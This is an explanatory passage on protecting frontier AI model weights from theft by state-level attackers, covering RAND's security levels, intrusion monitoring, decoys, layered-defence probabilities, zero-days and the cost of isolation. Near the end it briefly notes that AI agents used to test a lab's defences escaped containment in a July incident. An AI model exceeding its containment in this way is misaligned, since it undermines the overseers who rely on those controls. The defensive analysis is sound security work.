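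### Noticing an intruder

Defenders can look for what intruders do after a break-in, even when they can't search for traces of the flaw itself because they don't know about it. At RAND's third level, automated systems watch for changes such as a sudden rise in traffic or unusually long connections. At the fourth level, every communication for the most important machines has to match one of a few well-understood patterns, and anything else raises an alarm until someone explains it.

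The second approach works much better against a new kind of attack, but it is practical only on machines that do the same few things every day. It would raise alarms constantly on a researcher's workstation. RAND accepts that a lab may not be able to monitor everything this way.

Intruders also try to erase their tracks. RAND suggests sending logs to a separate network through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. An intruder who controls a machine could then stop it from sending new logs, but couldn't alter those already sent.

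A lab can also set traps, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open. OpenAI's plan includes such traps. RAND recommends them but adds that many experts think they don't work, presumably because a skilled intruder may recognise them.

The fast networks that connect GPUs in AI clusters have no points where defenders can inspect traffic or enforce rules, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an analysis by the US think tank FAI. An intruder who stays within such a network may be hard to detect, so it is more important to monitor the connections that lead out of it.

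### The arithmetic of layers

No single measure here is reliable enough to protect the weights, so labs combine several. Suppose an attacker has to get through four layers of defence, each with a one in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single shared flaw defeats all four layers. The attacker succeeds if the shared flaw exists, or if it doesn't and the four layers fail separately. The probability of success is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or just over 5%, about 500 times higher than before.

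| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance with a 5% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 5.00% |

Adding more layers does little to reduce risk when they can share a flaw. Going from two layers to eight cuts the risk from about 6% to 5%. Keeping two layers but halving the chance of a shared flaw would cut it to about 3.5%.

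Shared flaws are easy to create by accident. Four layers may all run on the same version of Linux, or trust the same login system. RAND's experts also worried about "break glass" accounts, which let a few administrators or lawyers access encryption keys in an emergency. An attacker who steals one may bypass every layer at once. RAND's fifth level forbids this kind of recovery for the keys to the weights, even though the data is then lost if a key is lost.

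RAND counts a security layer as independent only if it should hold when all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails the test. Thiergart and colleagues give an example in which a link between two sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. A flaw in one supplier's product would leave the other device working.

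### Why two zero-days differ from fifty

RAND asks for two independent security layers at its third level, four at its fourth and eight at its fifth. These numbers don't come from a formula and are best read as expert judgements about the attacker at each level. The third level is for attackers who occasionally have a zero-day. If the zero-day defeats one layer, the other should still hold. The fourth is for attackers who probably have many, and the fifth is for those who can produce new ones quickly.

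Attackers have assembled enough zero-days to get through several barriers. RAND reports that Operation Triangulation used four to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four.

A simple model shows why RAND treats 50 zero-days as different in kind from two. If each zero-day has a 10% chance of working against any given layer, independently of the others, an attacker with two has a 19% chance of getting through that layer (1 − 0.9²), and an attacker with 50 has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The table gives the chance of getting through all the layers, including when they are harder to attack.

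| Zero-days held | Chance that each works on a given layer | Two layers | Four layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3.6% | 0.13% | 0.0002% |
| 50 | 10% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 50 | 1% | 16% | 2.4% | 0.06% |

These probabilities are invented, and a real attacker would choose flaws to suit the target. But extra layers work extremely well against an attacker with two zero-days and hardly matter against one with 50 if each layer is ordinary commercial software. They become useful again only when each layer is so small and unusual that few zero-days work against it. This is probably the best argument for RAND's insistence, at its upper levels, on both more layers and much less exposed software in each.

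An attacker with a large stock of zero-days may also have one for the monitoring software, so RAND's fourth security level moves the limits and logs at the most critical points from software into hardware.

### Looking for zero-days in one's own software

RAND calls for the security team to include a significant number of experts who can find important new zero-days from the fourth security level up. At the fifth level, a dedicated team must continually search for flaws that could affect the model weights, much as Google's Project Zero does for widely used software.

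Ablon and Bogart pointed out that fixing flaws does little good if there are very many of them. Suppose a program contains 20 exploitable flaws, an attacker knows two, and the lab finds and fixes five at random. The chance that the lab fixes both of the attacker's flaws is 5/20 × 4/19, or about 5%, so the attacker almost certainly keeps at least one. If a much smaller program has only four flaws and the lab fixes three, that chance rises to 50%.

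Searching for flaws is therefore most useful after the lab has reduced the amount of exposed code. When a lab finds and reports flaws in open-source software, everyone else who uses it also benefits once the maintainers release a fix.

AI models make such searches less work. After the July incident, OpenAI used its own models to look for flaws in its critical infrastructure, and it plans to have them attack its research environments regularly. These regular tests would also catch mistakes made between reviews, such as a firewall rule that someone relaxed for an experiment and forgot to restore. But a lab that tests its defences with powerful agents has to contain those agents, and containment failed in July.

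### What isolation costs researchers

Most of the burden of isolation falls on researchers. RAND notes that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights, which even its third security level forbids outside an isolated network. A researcher could work in a closed room with no internet connection or phone, but couldn't look up documentation or install a missing package there.

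Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the burden by separating most research from the weights. Their design has a large network with no outside connections, which contains smaller "weight enclaves" for jobs that need the weights, such as training. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave. AI models carry out experiments in the larger network, in confined environments with looser rules.

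In this design, each enclave has to be in a single building, and a physical limit restricts how much data can leave it. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Training normally requires constant exchanges between GPUs, so Thiergart and colleagues say that spreading it across sites might become infeasible. They speculate, though, that some kinds of training could manage with one delivery of disks a day.

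Security measures can also make it harder to keep a service running. At RAND's fifth security level, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a serious failure. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which harm productivity, collaboration and a company's culture. Some thought the third level would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

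Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't may fall behind them, and that it would bear only part of the harm from a theft. This is a reason for a government to share the cost or require the same measures of every lab. Labs will also probably adopt the cheapest measures first, even if others would be more useful.

### Whether the fifth level is achievable

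In 2024, RAND wrote that reaching its fifth security level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the equipment needed didn't exist, including a tamper-proof device that would store a model's weights and run the model without ever releasing the weights.

Later assessments are more specific about what is missing, but none claims that anyone has reached the level. In an essay that cites sources from 2025, Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations. He proposes that the US government start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, then build full data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

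In a March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues aim to give labs the option of reaching the fifth level by 2028 or 2029, and of switching to it within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if labs start the slow parts now, because buildings take years to construct and chip designers take years to add security features. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their employees well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a leading state.

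According to a profile of Thiergart by MATS, an AI safety research programme, her team is building mock data centres of this kind with frontier labs, but the profile gives no results. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks in July on the draft standard, a separate RAND standard for the third level, and a US government framework. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that NIST published a first draft of its own guidance for AI data centres in August. These documents should make it easier for labs to compare their defences.

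The defences may not be ready when a lab needs them most. Thiergart and colleagues expect that to be when the lab is close to automating AI research, because its models would then be especially valuable to a rival state. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.
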